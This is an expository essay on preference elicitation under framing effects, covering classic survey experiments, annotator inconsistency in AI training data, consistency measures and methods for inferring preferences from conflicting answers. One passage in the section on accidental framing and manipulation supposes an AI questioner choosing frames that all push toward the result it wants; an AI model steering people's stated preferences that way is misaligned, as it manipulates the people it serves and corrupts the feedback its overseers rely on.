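# Eliciting human preferences in ways that resist framing effects and manipulation

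## Why one question does not settle what a person values

Preference elicitation means finding out what people want by asking them. Pollsters do it, doctors do it when they choose a treatment with a patient, and AI companies do it when they train systems on people's judgments. An elicitation protocol specifies which questions to ask, in what order, and how to draw a conclusion from the answers. The simplest kind is a single-query protocol, in which the questioner asks about each thing once, in one form, and takes the answer at face value.

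People often answer the same question differently when its wording, its place in a questionnaire or the answer options change, so a single answer may not show what they value. A frame is any part of how a question is asked (wording, order, answer format, reference point) that should not affect its substance. A framing effect is a change in a person's answer caused by a change of frame. In a many-frame protocol, the questioner (a person, an institution or an AI system) asks the same thing in several frames and compares the answers before drawing a conclusion. This makes it possible to detect a framing effect.

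Framing does not always change people's answers. Kalton and Schuman (1982), in *The Effect of the Question on Survey Responses*, reviewed decades of survey experiments and found many in which reordering closely related questions had no effect. In other experiments, a seemingly trivial change altered the results substantially, and they conceded that survey researchers could not predict which changes would matter. Someone with only a single answer also cannot tell whether asking the question differently would have changed it.

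### Two classic results

The best-known demonstration is a problem about a disease that Tversky and Kahneman gave to students at Stanford and the University of British Columbia in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981). One group of 152 read that the United States was preparing for an outbreak that would probably kill 600 people, and chose between two programmes. Program A would save 200 people. Program B had a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. Of this group, 72 percent chose A.

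A separate group of 155 read the same story with the outcomes described as deaths. Under Program C, 400 people would die. Under Program D, there was a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that all 600 would. Only 22 percent chose C, although 200 people live and 400 die under both A and C.

Tversky and Kahneman explained the reversal with prospect theory, their account of how people weigh risks. In this theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and each further unit of gain or loss counts for a little less than the one before. The words "saved" and "die" change the reference point. Suppose, for illustration, that the felt value of a number of lives, saved or lost, grows as its square root. Saving 200 people for certain is then worth about 14.1, and a one-in-three chance of saving 600 is worth about 8.2 (a third of 24.5), so people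 prefer the certain option. If they count deaths instead, 400 certain deaths feel like a loss of 20, and a two-in-three chance of 600 deaths feels like a loss of about 16.3, so they prefer the gamble. The full theory also adjusts the probabilities and gives losses more weight than gains, but the curve alone is enough to reverse the choice.

Nobody in this experiment answered both versions, so the figures don't show which students would have contradicted themselves. But if the two groups were alike, the 50-point gap between 72 and 22 percent means that at least half of the students would have given conflicting answers.

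The other classic result, published by Herbert Hyman and Paul Sheatsley in 1950, is older and concerns the order of questions rather than their wording. Interviewers asked Americans whether communist reporters should be free to work in the United States, and whether American reporters should be free to work in the Soviet Union. When the question about communist reporters came first, 36 percent would admit them; when it came second, 73 percent would. Support for letting American reporters work in the Soviet Union fell from 90 percent when that question came first to 66 percent when it came second. Depending on the order, a newspaper could have reported that most Americans wanted communist reporters kept out or that most would let them in.

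The usual explanation is a norm of evenhandedness. People find it awkward to claim a freedom for American reporters while denying it to Russian ones, so their answer to the first question affects their answer to the second. Later work has found the same pattern. *Conditional Order Effects* (Smith, 1982) analysed a version of the experiment that Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser had run on a national sample. Asking about Russian reporters first lowered support for American reporters only among people who had refused the Russians, as evenhandedness would predict. Smith warned that this result is harder to interpret than it looks, because the order of the questions also changes how many people refuse the Russians. He found a similar effect in a 1982 survey on compulsory national service, in which 43.4 percent strongly favoured it for young men when that question came first, and 33.1 percent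 when it followed the same question about young women.

The evenhandedness effect still occurs after the Cold War, and not only among Americans. In *Generalization of Classic Question Order Effects Across Cultures*, Stark and colleagues (2020) found this effect and one other order effect among 25,640 people in the United States and 11 other countries. The strength of the evenhandedness effect varied with national culture. Education made no difference to either effect, so choosing more educated respondents does not avoid the problem.

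### Three readings of an unstable answer

The answer to a question of fact can, in principle, be checked. Kalton and Schuman describe a telephone survey that asked about family income in steps. When interviewers started at $5,000 and worked up, 37.5 percent of respondents reported an income of $15,000 or more. When they started at $25,000 and worked down, 63.7 percent did. Tax returns would show which figure was nearer the truth, but there is no such record for opinions and preferences. Experiments can show that two forms of a question produce different answers but, as Kalton and Schuman point out, usually cannot show which form is better.

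So what the disagreement means is open to interpretation, and researchers have offered three readings that lead in quite different directions.

On the most optimistic reading the person has a stable preference and the question measures it with some error. Much of economics and machine learning builds this in. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, give the standard formula, which engineers call Boltzmann rationality:

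P(c) ∝ exp(β · E[U(c)])

Here P(c) is the probability that a person picks option c, E[U(c)] is the value the person expects from it, and β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 the choice is random, and when β is large the person almost always picks the best option. The model can account for occasional mistakes but not for framing effects, because two descriptions of the same programme have the same expected value and so should be chosen equally often, whatever the value of β. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore class framing effects as systematic departures from rational choice, which a noise term cannot account for.

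If people do have a stable preference beneath their answers, the remedy is better measurement. Repeating the question in the same frame will not help, because the frame biases the answers the same way each time. Using frames that bias answers in opposite directions might. In one of Schuman and Presser's experiments, 59.6 percent of respondents agreed that individuals are more to blame than social conditions for crime, but only 43.2 percent disagreed with the reverse statement. The two figures should match, and they probably differ because respondents tend to agree with whatever the interviewer reads out. If that tendency is equally strong for both statements, it cancels out and the midpoint of 51.4 percent is a fair estimate, but the two figures alone are not enough to confirm that it is equally strong.

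The psychologist Paul Slovic proposed in 1995 that people often have no finished preference to report, and instead build one while answering, from whatever considerations the question makes salient. This is called a constructed preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper on the data behind AI training, describe this view alongside a related idea from the political scientist John Zaller, that people hold a mixture of considerations and sample from it when asked. The journalist survey fits this account well. Many respondents presumably cared about both national security and fair dealing, and the question that came first made one of them more salient. Averaging the 36 and the 73 would give a number that reflects the mix of question orders as much as the people. Ghafouri and colleagues allow that a person who picks A over B in 75 percent of contexts has shown a weak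 preference for A that is worth recording, but their main advice for constructed preferences is to improve the questioning and interpret the answers with caution. A natural further step is to present the competing considerations together and let the person weigh them.

The most pessimistic reading is that the person had no opinion at all. The political scientist Philip Converse found in 1964 that answers to several political questions correlated only weakly when the same people answered them again months later. He concluded that many respondents had answered only to oblige the interviewer. Such answers are called non-attitudes. Schuman and Presser asked Americans about two pieces of proposed legislation so obscure that hardly anyone could have known of them, and 30 percent offered a view. When interviewers included "no opinion" among the choices, the share fell to 10 percent or less. Surveys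 can therefore reduce the problem by making it easy to decline and by giving little or no weight to answers that look random. But in most of Schuman and Presser's experiments, adding the "no opinion" option hardly changed the balance of opinion among those who still answered, so non-attitudes cannot account for every odd survey result.

Choosing the wrong remedy does damage. Averaging non-attitudes produces an estimate that looks precise but measures no real preference. Discarding constructed preferences as noise excludes people who care about the matter but are torn, and treating a simple measurement error as a deep conflict wastes the person's time. Yet these three cases are hard to tell apart from the outside. In surveys on taxes and on trust in business, Smith noticed that question order had large effects on people in the middle of the scale, and he guessed that many of them had no firm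 view. He looked for signs of low interest or knowledge but found only that the middle group on government spending voted less (32.8 percent were non-voters, against 22.3 percent overall). He called his explanation plausible but unproven. Ghafouri and colleagues also acknowledge that non-attitudes and constructed preferences overlap, and they separate them mainly by asking whether the subject gives a person anything to have a preference about.

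People who see that their choices conflict across two frames will normally want to reconsider. Tversky and Kahneman compare them to a traveller who notices that the relative heights of two mountains seem to change with the viewpoint, and so knows that some impression must be wrong. Sometimes seeing both frames is enough to resolve the conflict. In another of their problems, students made two choices about money together, and 73 percent picked a pair of options that combined to give a 25 percent chance of winning $240 and a 75 percent chance of losing $760. Only 3 percent picked the pair that gave the same chances of winning $250 and losing $750. When the experimenters presented these two combined gambles to a new group, all 86 students chose the better one. The disease problem has no such resolution, so a person can study both versions at length and still not know which choice to give up.

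### Accidental framing and manipulation

Every question has some wording and some place in the order, so a questioner cannot avoid framing. Most framing is accidental, whereas manipulation steers a person's answers or preferences toward a result the questioner wants, without giving the person good reasons for it. Tversky and Kahneman borrow an example from the economist Richard Thaler. When shops proposed to charge card users more than cash customers, credit-card industry representatives asked that the difference be called a "cash discount" and not a "credit-card surcharge". The prices were the same under either label, but people mind paying a surcharge more than missing a discount, and the industry wanted them to keep using cards.

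A frame shifts a person's answer in the same way whether it is accidental or deliberate. Accidental frames push in different directions, so their effects may balance out over a varied set of questions. But a questioner with a goal will choose frames that all push the same way, and can do so without saying anything false. The less settled a person's preference is, the more these frames can shift their answers. This is more worrying when the questioner is an AI system whose own success depends on what it concludes the person wants.

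Deliberate framing is not always manipulation. Tversky and Kahneman note that people deliberately frame choices for themselves when they need help with self-control. The journalist survey is a harder case. A campaigner for press freedom might always ask about American reporters first, knowing how the order affects the answers. The campaigner chose the order for its result, but it prompts the thought that one should grant others the freedoms one claims, which is a good reason to change one's mind. It seems fairer to call this manipulation when the campaigner also makes sure that the person never sees the questions in the other order.

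### How AI training collects preferences

These old survey problems now also arise in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which AI companies use to fit language models to people's judgments. Paid annotators read two responses from a model and mark the one they prefer, or give a single response a score. Engineers then train a second model, the reward model, to predict those judgments, and adjust the language model so that its responses earn high predicted scores. Annotators usually judge each item only once, a single-query protocol. This is partly to save money, since repeating or rewording an item costs as much as a judgment on something new. Under the noisy-choice model, asking the same person again also seems wasteful, because random errors should average out over many people and many items. That reasoning fails for framing effects, which may not average out. Ghafouri and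 colleagues found that annotators often contradict themselves in the few datasets that allow a check. They note that in the more widely used datasets the same person rarely rates the same output twice, so consistency usually can't be checked.

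## Asking in several ways and measuring the disagreement

If each person answers only once, no later analysis can measure how consistent their answers are. The questioner therefore has to plan the repeats and rewordings before asking the first question, and this planning is most of the work in a many-frame protocol.

### Building the set of questions

The questioner first writes down, in one sentence, the question that every version must express, such as "Should waiting time count for more than expected benefit when a kidney becomes available?" A topic such as "attitudes to transplants" is too broad, because two questions about it can differ in substance, and people can then answer them differently without contradicting themselves.

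The questioner then chooses what to vary. Asking people whether they agree with a statement, and separately with its reverse, exposes the habit of agreeing with whatever the interviewer reads out. Changing the order of the questions, or which option appears on the left, shows whether position affects the answers. The questioner can also change the reference point, as in the switch from lives saved to lives lost, or ask about a general principle and then a particular case. Asking the same person the same question in exactly the same words on another day shows how much their answers vary even when the framing doesn't change.

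The answer format can change which option people seem to prefer. Psychologists have known since 1971 that people may choose A over B but give B the higher rating. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) suggests a reason, based on annotators' explanations of their judgments of AI responses. When they ranked two responses, they talked about the differences, such as one being "a bit unnatural" beside the other. When they rated, they mostly explained why each response was good. Ratings also depend on how each person uses the scale. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) compared the two formats for aesthetic judgments and found that the share of top and bottom scores ranged from 10 to 81 percent across annotators. Annotators agreed more when they made choices. Each annotator's ranking correlated with the group's at between 0.78 and 0.92, compared with 0.71 to 0.87 for ratings. But a choice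 does not record how much better the winner was, which is a reason to collect both.

Someone then has to write the variants and check that they mean the same thing. Ghafouri and colleagues accept "Is this response helpful?" and "Does this response assist the user effectively?" as a pair. They reject pairing "Is this response accurate?" with "Is this response accurate and complete?" because the second also requires completeness. They estimate that a skilled writer needs two to four hours for 1,000 such pairs. That allows 7 to 14 seconds a pair, which is surely too little when the whole comparison depends on this work.

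The questioner must also decide who sees which version. If each person sees one version, chosen at random, the difference between the groups' answers gives the average effect of the wording without anyone having to answer an extra question. Bloem and Rahman (2024) used this design in *What I say depends on how you ask*. It cannot show which individuals would have answered differently if they had seen the other version. To find that out, the questioner has to ask the same person both versions, but people who recognise a question may repeat their earlier answer just to look consistent.

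Spacing and shuffling reduce that risk. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend putting at least 20 other items between a question and its repeat, and preferably repeating it in a different session. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two patients should get a kidney, over several sessions about 45 hours apart on average. Each time a pair of patients came up again, the researchers reshuffled the order of the facts and randomly swapped the patients between left and right.

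Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that 5 to 8 percent of each person's items be repeats, and that a reliable score for an individual takes 15 to 20 repeats. People who judge few items won't reach that number. Someone who judges 100, for example, would see only 5 to 8 repeats. On a job of 10,000 judgments at 50 cents each, repeating 5 percent adds $250 to a budget of $5,000. They estimate that adding rewordings raises the extra cost to between 15 and 25 percent, though in their worked example it is only 7 to 10 percent. A full validation, with retests after a week or two and interviews, adds at least 50 percent to the cost of the original job.

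Attention checks are questions that any attentive respondent gets right. In Keswani and colleagues' checks, one of the two patients would gain no years of life and was certain to reject the kidney. The researchers discarded every session in which a participant got a check wrong. Such checks have to be separate from the questions under study, because a questioner who treats inconsistency as proof of inattention will remove people whose preferences are unsettled and then report that preferences are stable. Ghafouri and colleagues also advise offering an "unsure" option, with no penalty for using it.

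Finally, the questioner must decide how large a difference counts as a disagreement. Two answers to a yes-or-no question either match or don't, but hardly anyone gives exactly the same number twice on a 100-point scale. Ghafouri and colleagues use a cutoff of 15 points, but suggest two better-grounded ways to choose one. The questioner can measure how much attentive people's answers vary on clear cases and set the cutoff 1.5 to 2 standard deviations above the average difference, or can work out how large a difference would change the decision that depends on the answers. Either way, the questioner should set the cutoff before seeing the answers.

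### One question in five frames

Suppose a hospital wants to know whether Anna, a member of its patients' panel, would give waiting time priority over years of life gained when deciding who gets a kidney. Patient A has waited 7 years and would live 10 years longer with the transplant. Patient B has waited 3 years and would live 15 years longer. Anna and her answers are invented.

| Frame | What Anna reads | Her answer | Favours |
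|---|---|---|---|
| Principle | "Waiting time should count for more than years of life gained." | Agrees | A |
| Reversed principle | "Years of life gained should count for more than waiting time." | Disagrees | A |
| Choice | The facts about both patients. "Who should get the kidney?" | Patient A | A |
| Separate ratings | The same facts on two separate pages. "How strong is this patient's claim, from 0 to 100?" | A: 70, B: 80 | B |
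| Loss | The same facts, with 10 and 15 years of life lost. "Who should go without?" | Patient A | B |

Three answers favour A and two favour B, but not every mismatch is a contradiction. The answers to the loss question and the choice question conflict directly, because the patients and the facts are the same. The ratings favour B by only 10 points, which is within the 15-point cutoff, so they are closer to a tie. Anna can also agree that waiting time counts for more in general while thinking that five extra years of life outweigh four extra years of waiting in this case. A general principle rarely strictly contradicts a judgment about a particular case, because the principle does not specify amounts. The two principles are not exact opposites either, since someone who gives both considerations equal weight would disagree with both.

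One clear conflict remains, but the frame may not have caused it. Anna may find the case so close that she would change her answer even if the hospital asked her the same question twice. So the set needs to repeat the choice question two days later, with the patients' positions swapped. If many people in Anna's position change their answers between the two choice questions as often as between the choice and loss questions, there is no effect of the loss wording to explain.

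### When two wordings carry different information

All of this assumes that the versions are equivalent. The common view that framing effects are evidence of incoherent decisions, described in the reference entry *Framing Effects*, depends on the same assumption.

Sher and McKenzie (2006), in *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames*, object that logical equivalence is too weak a test, because a listener can learn something from which of two equivalent descriptions a speaker chooses. They call two frames information equivalent when that choice supports no inference that matters for the decision. They argue that different answers count against a person's rationality only when the frames are equivalent in this stronger sense.

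In a standard example of framing, people judge minced beef more favourably when the label reads "75% lean" than when it reads "25% fat". The traditional explanation is that "lean" has more pleasant associations. Leong (2017) describes another theory that treats the effect as a bias, in which people who read "lean" recall favourable evidence first and therefore recall more of it overall. But Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026) set out a rational explanation. Labelling the beef by its lean share suggests that it is leaner than usual, while labelling it by its fat share suggests that it is fattier than usual. It is reasonable for shoppers who don't know what is typical to use that information.

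The hospital's loss question may work the same way. Asking who should "go without" could suggest to Anna that the staff think both patients are owed the kidney and want to keep the total loss small. If she takes this as guidance from people who know more than she does, her two answers are reasonable responses to two different messages.

Because wording can carry information, a changed answer is not always an inconsistency. Swapping left and right gives the respondent almost no new information, so a changed answer there counts fully. A changed answer between "lean" and "fat", or between "get the kidney" and "go without", shows only that the wording made a difference, and the questioner should find out what the person inferred before counting it against them. The questioner can reduce the problem in advance by putting the missing facts into both versions, such as how fatty beef usually is.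 Telling respondents that a computer picks the wording at random should also help, since a random choice reveals nobody's opinion, although people may still draw the inference out of habit. Even when it is sensible for respondents to take the questioner's hint, the survey has a problem, because their answers then partly reflect the questioner's opinion.

### Measures of disagreement

The simplest measure is the within-person framing difference. If a person gives the scores s₁ and s₂ to two versions of a question, the difference is |s₁ − s₂|. It helps to average the signed difference, s₁ − s₂, as well. Ghafouri and colleagues examined harm ratings for two requests about reverse-engineering software, and the averages were almost identical, at 48.2 and 49.3 out of 100. Yet 22.2 percent of the raters gave the two requests scores more than 30 points apart. Some rated the first request higher and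 others the second, so the differences largely cancelled out in the averages.

Test-retest agreement is the share of repeated questions to which a person gives the same answer again, or a score within the cutoff. It needs a correction for luck. Someone who says yes to nine questions in ten at random will agree with themselves 82 percent of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). A common correction, Cohen's kappa, is

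κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

so if this person's observed agreement is 90 percent, kappa is only 0.08/0.18, or about 0.44.

When the same question comes up many times, Keswani and colleagues use response stability:

RS = (times the person gave their more frequent answer) / (times the question came up)

Someone who picks patient A in five of six presentations scores 0.83 under the formula. The paper's text describes the measure as the share of answers that deviate from the more frequent one. That share could never exceed one half, but the paper gives the range as 0.5 to 1, so the formula must be the intended definition.

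Pure guessing produces a response stability score well above 0.5, because the formula counts whichever answer came up more often. A person who flips a coin will average about 0.66 over six presentations and 0.62 over ten. Response stability also looks better than test-retest agreement for the same behaviour. A person who gives one answer 80 percent of the time will contradict themselves on about a third of all pairs of askings. Comparing studies therefore requires checking which of the two measures each one reports.

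Choices between pairs can also be checked for cycles. If Anna prefers patient A to B, B to C and C to A, no ranking fits her answers. Perhaps she chose A over B because of waiting time, B over C because of the number of dependent children, and C over A because of years of life. Someone who chose by flipping a coin would produce a cycle in a quarter of all triples on average (two of the eight possible patterns), and five patients give ten triples to examine. An advantage over rewording is that nobody has to establish that two sentences mean the same thing. But a cycle does not show which of the three choices Anna should give up, and the absence of cycles does not show that her reasons are good, since someone who always favoured the patient with the shorter name would never produce one.

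### How much people disagree with themselves

Bloem and Rahman presented six statements about mobile banking to 3,931 people in Bangladesh and randomly assigned each person to one of two wordings. One group heard that mobile banking is trustworthy, safe for saving, safe for transactions, too expensive, hard to use and not for someone like them. The other group heard the opposite of each statement. Both groups therefore heard three favourable and three unfavourable statements, which is the standard precaution against people who agree with everything.

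For all six statements, the favourable wording brought more favourable answers. The gap was 21.0 percentage points for ease of use, 17.7 for trust, 16.5 for safe transactions, 13.9 for safe saving, 8.8 for being "for someone like me" and 6.7 for cost. The ease-of-use gap does not come from people who consider the service neither easy nor hard to use. They would reject both statements, and the researchers counted rejecting "hard to use" as favourable, so their answers should have made the unfavourable wording look better.

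Mixing favourable and unfavourable statements did not solve the problem. When Bloem and Rahman combined the six answers into an index, the average for heads of household was 0.05 with one mix of wordings and −0.33 with the other. But their regression shows that heads of household were less favourable than other people under both mixes, by 0.24 and 0.17, and the difference between these gaps could easily be due to chance. Bloem and Rahman present the change in the average as evidence that framing can reverse the sign of a relationship between attitudes and personal characteristics. The regression supports only the weaker claim that the wording changed how favourable everyone seemed to be and left the difference between groups roughly the same. The wording effect is therefore less of a problem for comparing groups than for estimating how many people trust mobile banking.

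They advise randomising the wording across respondents in every such survey and reporting the two results as bounds on the true figure. These bounds work only if the two wordings err in opposite directions. If respondents also wanted to please an interviewer who seemed keen on mobile banking, both figures would be too high.

Since nobody in Bangladesh heard both versions, the study can't show how any one person's answers would differ between them. Keswani and colleagues questioned the same people repeatedly but kept the wording fixed. They recruited 1,410 people and invited them to five sessions. Of the 1,227 who passed the attention checks, the results cover the 404 who completed at least three sessions. In each session, participants made 60 choices between two patients described by eight facts, such as years on the waiting list, dependent children, past violent crimes and years of life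 to be gained. Six of the pairs appeared twice in every session.

On average, people departed from their usual answer in 6 to 20 percent of the repeats, depending on the pair. They were most consistent when seven facts favoured one patient and one favoured the other, and less consistent when the facts were evenly split. The 20 percent figure is probably one minus response stability. If so, pure guessing would give 34 to 38 percent, so on the hardest pairs the average participant departed from their usual answer more than half as often as someone guessing would. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study from the same group with fewer than 50 people and ten sessions, similarly found that participants changed their answers on controversial cases about 10 to 18 percent of the time on average.

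People's answers were less stable when their other choices suggested that the two options were closely balanced for them, and when they seemed to weigh more of the eight facts. People who took longer to answer were also slightly less stable. This pattern fits indecision better than carelessness. Less stable people were also harder to predict. When Keswani and colleagues trained simple AI models on each person's choices, the error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the least stable group than for the most stable.

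The study may understate how much ordinary respondents waver, because two thirds of those who passed the attention checks did not complete three sessions, and those who stayed were probably more conscientious. Some of the instability may also be a framing effect, since the order of the facts and the position of the patients changed at every repeat. The design cannot separate this effect from answers that would have changed anyway.

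Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistency in two existing collections of AI training data. In PRISM, people score the replies of AI models in conversation. In PluriHarms, 100 people rate how harmful various requests to an AI would be, from 0 to 100. Few items in either collection were repeated on purpose, so the researchers used software to find similar ones. The software converts each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and treats two texts as similar when their embeddings point in nearly the same direction. The researchers counted a conflict when one person scored two similar items at least 15 points apart, and found conflicts in 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (19.9 percent) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7 percent).

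Both rates need heavy discounting. Of the 136 conflicts in PRISM, 135 involve identical prompts but only 65 involve identical replies. So in more than half of them, someone gave different scores to different replies, which is what a rater is supposed to do. The same problem probably explains why the rate jumps to about 55 percent in an appendix that counts 43,933 pairs at the same similarity cutoff. It also casts doubt on the claim that the typical PRISM annotator conflicted on more than half of their similar pairs. When the researchers required the same prompt, reply and AI model, 44 cases remained. These are real contradictions, with scores that differ by 35 points on average. But there is no count of how many identical repeats received consistent scores, so we can't calculate a rate from these cases.

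The researchers read the 44 conflicts and sorted them by type. They classed 25 (57 percent) as non-attitudes, including one where an annotator had scored the same polite reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. They classed 14 (32 percent) as constructed preferences. In one of these, a noncommittal answer on whether Kanye West is a good role model got scores of 87 and 54, and the answer can be seen as either balanced or evasive. Four (9 percent) were measurement artifacts, where an annotator had apparently not read the reply. One annotator gave 47 and then 1 to a reply that only repeated the question. The last conflict was a genuine but unsettled preference, about an AI that agreed with a political statement. Every conflict over a greeting or a similar formula came out as a non-attitude, which the researchers count as evidence for the scheme. But this result was close to guaranteed, because the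 coders had asked of each item whether anyone could plausibly hold a preference about it.

In PluriHarms, software matched seven pairs of requests, but a researcher judged that only three pairs asked for the same thing. The other four differed in ways that ought to change the rating, such as whether the potential victims were under 12 or in their mid-teens. Across the three equivalent pairs, 70.8 percent of raters gave the two versions ratings within 15 points of each other, and 16.7 percent gave ratings more than 30 points apart. The most worrying pair was two requests for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems. They averaged 79.6 in one wording and 64.7 in the other, and one rater gave them 100 and 0.

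Three pairs is a very small sample, and Sher and McKenzie's objection applies to all of them. One pair has a question about the degrees Goldman Sachs executives commonly hold and another about where its chief executive studied. Both are harmless, but they are different questions. In the software pair, only one version adds that the researcher will not exploit the weaknesses. For another pair, Ghafouri and colleagues treat a reassurance like this as a good reason for a lower harm rating. They also surveyed only 15 people, using two pairs of harm questions. Two people (about 13 percent) moved by 15 points or more, and one of the two pairs showed a statistically significant shift.

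The paper's most striking claim is that removing inconsistent raters reverses the majority verdict on whether a request is harmful for 18.6 percent of requests. This claim rests on a different measure. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the requests into themes such as privacy or self-harm, then divided the variation in each person's ratings within a theme by the variation in random sets of that person's ratings. A ratio near 1 means that the person's ratings are no more alike within a theme than across themes, which the researchers read as a sign of weak or absent preferences. Raters with below-median ratios judged requests 13.2 points more harmful on average. The researchers then simulated votes by five raters, a realistic number for AI training, and compared the verdicts of consistent raters with those of the whole pool.

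But requests within a theme are not the same question. A careful reader who separates a harmless privacy question from a request for help with stalking will get a higher ratio than someone who gives every privacy request a 20. So the result shows that the choice of raters can change safety verdicts, but not whether the excluded raters were the unreliable ones. The size of the effect is also uncertain. In an appendix, the researchers count 17 reversed verdicts when only consistent raters vote and 11 when only inconsistent raters do, but they don't explain how these yield 18.6 percent. They also don't report how many verdicts would flip between two random panels of five. They say nobody has yet tested whether such filtering produces better AI models. Screening raters in advance looks unpromising too, since age, education, politics and personality predicted almost none of the differences in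 the ratio.

The first two of the three studies provide most of the evidence. Wording can move the share of favourable answers by up to a fifth, and people asked the same hard moral question again depart from their usual answer up to a fifth of the time. We don't know how often AI annotators contradict themselves on truly identical material, but the 44 cases show that they sometimes do so drastically.

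### What agreement cannot show

If answers agree across frames and days, the questioner can rule out much of the noise. But the answers may still not express the preference the questioner meant to ask about.

People may understand a word differently and each stick to their own understanding. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of "helpful", which one annotator may take to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third practical enough to act on. Each annotator can answer consistently every time the question is repeated or reworded. Their disagreement with one another will then look like a clash of values, and a company might build a separate model for each taste when it only needed a clearer question. Detecting these different understandings takes other methods. In a cognitive interview, a researcher asks people to explain how they understood the question and reached their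 answer, and Ghafouri and colleagues suggest 10 to 20 such interviews. Differential item functioning analysis looks for a question that two groups answer differently even though they answer related questions alike, which suggests that the groups read that question differently. Breaking "helpful" into "accurate", "complete" and "clearly written" may prevent the problem.

Agreement between a person's answers can also grow for poor reasons. In the kidney study, the most consistent participants relied increasingly on the one fact they cared about most. These people may have worked out what mattered to them, or they may have got tired and taken a shortcut, as Keswani and colleagues point out, and their choices look the same either way.

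*Coherent Arbitrariness* (Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, 2003) poses the hardest problem for consistency checks. In six experiments, people valued familiar products and simple pleasant or unpleasant experiences after considering an arbitrary number, in some cases taken from their own social security number. The number strongly influenced their first valuation. Their later valuations were sensible relative to the first, in that they valued better or larger items more highly. Ariely and colleagues call this an "illusion of order" because the valuations look as if stable preferences had produced them. The effect persisted as people gained experience with a product, and it also appeared when they gave valuations in terms other than money.

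Checking only whether a person's answers are consistent with each other won't reveal that an accidental starting point set their overall level. Suppose two people have the same tastes, but one starts from $20 for a plain pair of headphones and the other from $80. Both will pass the check, because each will value a better pair more and a worse pair less, and neither will have circular preferences. Both may also repeat their figures a week later.

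MIT Media Lab's *Arbitrary Coherence in Behavioral Economics* describes preferences as malleable until a first decision "imprints" them, after which they stay largely fixed. If that is right, a person's answers may agree across many frames because the first answer created the preference. One person's answers can't distinguish this from a preference that was already there, however many frames the questioner uses. The questioner can detect the effect only by randomizing which frame and number each person sees first, then comparing the groups. If the groups still differ after everyone has answered every version, the version they saw first influenced their answers.

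## Estimating a preference from answers that disagree

A hospital that has collected Anna's conflicting answers about the two kidney patients still has to decide what to conclude from them. Statisticians, economists and computer scientists have proposed several methods, which produce a corrected percentage, a partial ranking, a range or a recommendation. Each adds an assumption that the answers cannot confirm, and changing the assumption can reverse the conclusion.

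### A choice model with a term for the frame

The simplest method keeps the noisy-choice model and adds a term for the frame. With only two options, A and B, the Boltzmann formula depends only on the difference between their values, so an analyst can write

P(A over B in frame f) = σ(u_A − u_B + b_f)

Here u_A and u_B are how much the person values options A and B, and b_f is how much frame f pushes them towards A. The logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), turns any number into a probability. If the person values the options equally and the frame gives no push, they pick A half the time.

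The method takes the share choosing A in each frame, either across a group of people or across one person's repeated answers, and estimates the share that would choose A without any push from the framing.

Suppose 80 percent choose A in one frame and 40 percent in another. Reversing the logistic function turns 80 percent into 1.386 and 40 percent into −0.405. This gives two equations:

u_A − u_B + b₁ = 1.386
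u_A − u_B + b₂ = −0.405

Subtracting one equation from the other shows that the two pushes differ by 1.79. But the two equations contain three unknowns (the difference in value and the two pushes), so many solutions fit the data equally well. If the frames push equally hard in opposite directions, the difference in value is the midpoint, 0.49, and the corrected share is about 62 percent. If the first frame is neutral, the corrected share is 80 percent. If the second is neutral, it is 40 percent, and most people prefer B. If both frames push towards A, it is below 40 percent.

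Adding frames does not help, because each one adds an equation and an unknown, so ten frames give ten equations with eleven unknowns.

The design of the questions sometimes justifies the missing assumption. If people favour whatever is on the left of the screen, that habit pushes them towards A when A is on the left and equally hard away from A when the questioner swaps the positions. The two pushes are then b and −b, which leaves two equations with two unknowns, and 62 percent is a well-supported answer. Most changes of wording have no such symmetry. In Tversky and Kahneman's disease problem, assuming equal and opposite pushes gives a corrected share of 46 percent for the certain option. But their theory gives losses more weight than gains, so the push may well be stronger when the outcomes are described as deaths.

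The model also assumes that a frame affects everyone equally. If it affects some people strongly and others not at all, a single corrected percentage hides that difference.

### Keeping only the rankings that no frame reverses

An analyst who does not want to guess how much a frame shifts answers can leave the disputed comparisons open. *Beyond Revealed Preference* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2008) gives a rule for this. The rule uses a record of what a person chooses from each set of options in each frame. It ranks option x above option y if the person never chooses y when x is available, whatever the frame. This usually leaves some pairs of options unranked.

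Anna's answers conflict when she is asked who should get the kidney and who should go without it, so the rule does not rank patients A and B. Suppose a third patient, C, has waited one year and would live only two years longer with the transplant, and Anna never gives C the kidney in any frame. The rule then ranks both A and B above C, but her answers still do not settle the hospital's choice between A and B.

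The same rule applies when an arbitrary starting number affects a person's answer. Suppose someone would pay up to $20 for headphones after thinking about a low number and up to $80 after thinking about a high one. The rule ranks buying above not buying at prices below $20, ranks it below not buying at prices above $80, and gives no ranking in between. This unranked range narrows as the starting number's effect shrinks, and becomes a single price when there is no effect.

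Bernheim and Rangel also deal with cycles. Suppose someone picks a over b, b over c, and c over a. If the questioner asks only about pairs, the rule produces the same cycle and no best option. But if the person also picks a when all three are available, then they have chosen a when c was available and c when a was available, so the rule no longer ranks a against c. It still ranks a above b and b above c, so a is the only option with nothing ranked above it. Bernheim and Rangel prove that cycles disappear in this way whenever the record covers every finite set of options. A questioner who finds a cycle in Anna's choices between pairs should therefore ask her about all three patients together.

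They justify the rule on the grounds that choices deserve respect because they are choices, and they don't claim that it uncovers a hidden preference. The rule never implies that a person was wrong to choose something in a frame that counts, and they prove that no other rule with this property settles more comparisons.

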